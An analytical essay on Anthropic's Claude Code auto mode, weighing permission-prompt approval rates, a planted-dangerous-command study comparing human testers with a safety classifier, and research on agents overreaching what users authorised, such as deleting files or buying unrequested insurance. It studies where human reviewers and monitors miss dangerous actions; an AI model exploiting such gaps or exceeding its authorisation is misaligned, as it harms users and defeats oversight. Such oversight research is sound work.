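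Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published earlier in 2026, reports that users approved 93% of permission prompts. The August post reports 97%. Anthropic blames these high rates on approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. It accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but thinks rates this high suggest that many users approve without reading.

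However, a perfect reviewer would also have a very high approval rate. If 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous, someone who refuses only the dangerous commands approves 99.9% of prompts, which is more than real users do. Someone who catches only 14% of the dangerous commands and refuses nothing else approves 99.99%. Their approval rates differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, even though the second reviewer approves 86% of the dangerous commands. If dangerous commands are anywhere near this rare, users must reject most of the 3% they turn down for other reasons.

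The rise from 93% to 97% is hard to interpret for the same reason. Users may have become less careful, or newer models may have proposed fewer bad commands. The mix of users and prompts may also have changed as people set up rules to skip some prompts.

Even a conscientious programmer has a reason to skim. If 1 prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and missing it costs $1,000, the average prompt has $1 at stake. If the programmer's time costs $2 a minute, that justifies at most 30 seconds of reading per prompt, even if reading would catch every danger. If the agent can reach a live database and a mistake would cost $100,000, the average stake at the same rate of danger is $100. Approving prompts at a glance could therefore be reckless on a live system, even where it could be sensible on a practice project.

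Surveys give more direct evidence that programmers often don't read permission requests closely. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle these requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so many people seem to save their attention for certain requests rather than give up on checking.

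Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The rate was nearly the same, 61%, among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% against 43%), and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. These figures are self-reported, so developers may have understated how often they skip close review.

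Even a programmer who reads a prompt carefully may not know what she is approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. The paper identifies 31 cases in which the prompt was uninformative because it showed a command but not its effects on the user's files.

### One dangerous command in each session

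To measure whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

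The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, so we can calculate the rest of the table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | **937** | **116** | **1,053** |

Having a tester check every command the classifier allowed would have stopped only six more commands and raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers refused 15% of the commands the classifier blocked and 5% of those it allowed, so the testers and the classifier missed some of the same commands.

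The 13.6% may not apply to programmers at work. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which could have made them careless. But they knew they were being evaluated, and a command unrelated to their task should have stood out. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 64% checked unexpected requests more carefully. Even if working programmers caught dangerous commands at three times the testers' rate, they would still miss more than half of them.

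The comparison also leaves out false alarms. A program that blocked every command would catch every dangerous one but be useless. Figures Anthropic had published for an earlier version of the classifier show that it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

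Anthropic conceded in that earlier post that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who already reviewed every action carefully. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, which is reasonable advice for a reviewer far more attentive than the average tester.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked quickly from the start. Randomly choosing when each tester saw the dangerous command, within a fixed number of prompts, would rule this out, but Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor chose the timing.

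### Why people miss rare dangers

Research on visual search offers another explanation. In these experiments, people look for a target in a cluttered picture, such as a knife in an X-ray of a suitcase. They miss a larger share of the targets when few pictures contain one, even though the targets are just as visible. One reason is that people stop searching sooner after seeing many pictures without a target. They also demand stronger evidence before they report one, because doubtful shapes have nearly always been harmless.

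An invented example shows how much the demand for stronger evidence can matter. Suppose a screener gives every suitcase a suspicion score. Harmless suitcases average 0 and dangerous ones average 3, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If *p* is the share of suitcases that are dangerous, she makes the fewest mistakes by stopping every suitcase that scores above

1.5 + ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)/3.

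If half the suitcases are dangerous, the cut-off is 1.5 and she misses 7% of the dangerous ones. If 1 in 100 is dangerous, the cut-off rises to about 3.0 and she misses 51%, although her eyesight and the suitcases are the same.

This cut-off is best only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the best cut-off for the rare case falls back to 1.5. A programmer loses a few seconds if she refuses a safe command but may lose a database if she approves a dangerous one, so she should be much more suspicious than the rarity of danger alone would justify. But each safe command she approves without reading saves her time and does no harm, so she learns from experience to be less suspicious.

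The effect probably carries over in part to permission prompts. A short command contains little to search through, so stopping early matters mainly for long ones. Demanding stronger evidence could affect any repeated yes-or-no decision, not just those involving pictures. The drop from 17% to 5% is what one would expect if every safe prompt made danger seem less likely.

Habituation, the tendency to pay less attention to a warning after seeing it many times, would also produce the same drop. Salerno and colleagues compare it with what practitioners told them about permission prompts. Anthropic's testers all saw one dangerous prompt. To separate habituation from the rarity of dangerous prompts, researchers could give everyone 50 prompts and make one dangerous for half the people and ten for the rest. If rarity matters, the people who see ten should catch a larger share.

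People caught a much larger share of problems in an independent experiment where problems were more common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance. People who had to approve every action blocked 60% of the seven, over four times the rate among Anthropic's testers. But the prompts also described each action in plain language, so how common the problems were may explain only some of the difference.

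Another group in the same experiment saw only ten prompts, including all seven overreaching actions, because a model had already approved the other actions. This raised the share of prompts that deserved a refusal from 39% to 70%, yet people blocked slightly fewer of the seven (54%), so removing safe prompts didn't make them more discerning. Dangerous prompts were common in both groups, though, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when only one prompt in hundreds is dangerous.

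People may check an agent's code more carefully for a while after seeing it fail. In Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues' *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose code sometimes had a hidden defect. They caught the defect in 12 of 24 tasks that came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These are very small samples, and some tasks were much harder than others, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

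### Why users reject more plans than commands

Users who were equally observant with plans and commands could still produce Anthropic's figures, including the 39% rejection rate for plans that it presents as evidence of closer scrutiny. Suppose users notice 75% of the plans and 75% of the commands that don't match what they want, and reject nothing else. If 52% of plans and 4% of commands don't match, users will reject 39% of plans and 3% of commands.

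The survey by Wu and colleagues gives some support to this explanation. Developers were more likely to step in because an agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or changed more than they had asked (51%) than because it was about to run a risky command (34%). A misunderstanding often shows in a plan, before any command runs. However, the survey covered stepping in during the work, not rejecting plans.

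A user may also reject a plan that has nothing wrong with it. Reading a plan for a password-reset page might remind her that the link should expire after an hour, so she sends the plan back with that requirement added. She loses little because no work has started. People who ask for a plan may also be more careful than those who don't.

A rejection rate can't show how many bad plans get through, either. Both rows of this invented example end at 39%:

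| | Plans that miss what the user wants | Share of these rejected | Share of good plans rejected | All plans rejected | Approved plans that miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better plans, close reading | 40% | 90% | 5% | 39% | 7% |
| Worse plans, loose reading | 60% | 55% | 15% | 39% | 44% |

Programmers may be approving commands without reading them carefully, since people in the earlier experiment on editing agents' plans trusted flawed plans as much as sound ones.

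To tell the explanations apart, Anthropic would need to know which plans and commands were wrong. Independent judges could compare a sample of both, including those that users approved, with what the user wanted. If users had rejected a larger share of the bad plans than of the bad commands, without also rejecting a larger share of the good plans, that would suggest they read plans more closely. If the shares were the same, it would mean that plans are wrong more often. A cleaner test would be to plant the same mistake in the plan for some users and in a command for others.

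Reading time would also help, if adjusted for length, because a plan takes longer to read than a command. Asking users how sure they were would help less. The people studied by Dissanayake and colleagues were nearly as confident when they missed a defect as when they caught it, but they spent 5.8 minutes on the tasks where they missed it and 10.8 minutes on the others. Some of that extra time presumably went into fixing the defect.

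### Anthropic's interest in fewer prompts

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and approval prompts make it less attractive. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. The August post adds that business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). Customers benefit from this, but so does Anthropic, which earns more when its agents do more work.

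Anthropic commissioned the test with 1,053 people and published the result in a post announcing the product change that the result supports. This doesn't make the figures wrong, and Anthropic has also published some that are unfavorable to its classifier. But no outside group appears to have repeated the comparison. Outside firms have tested the classifier against deliberate attacks, in work that Anthropic arranged, but they didn't measure how well people would have done.

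Anthropic's data from real use are weaker evidence than the test. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Another weakness is that a model graded the harm.

On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that constantly asking people to approve actions doesn't keep them safe. He also noted that the classifier let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting attacks. An independent test of human reviewers should use programmers working on their own projects and count false alarms as well as misses.

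### More code than people can review

If a programmer stops approving individual commands, more of the checking falls to whoever reviews the finished code, and those reviewers may already have too much to do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

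The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Because volume also grew, roughly nine times as many pull requests went without any human review.

The share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but approved about twice as many pull requests without comment as before. As with permission prompts, a silent approval could mean that the reviewer found nothing wrong or barely looked.

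He et al. cite two findings as evidence against a sudden drop in code quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures miss security holes, service failures and code that becomes hard to maintain. The study also covered only one company, which had unlimited AI budgets and was unusually keen on the technology.

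Open-source projects show a less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it.

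Reviewing the finished code also can't replace checking commands. If the agent deletes a folder of family photographs while building the password-reset page, the programmer's colleague won't see the deletion in the pull request.
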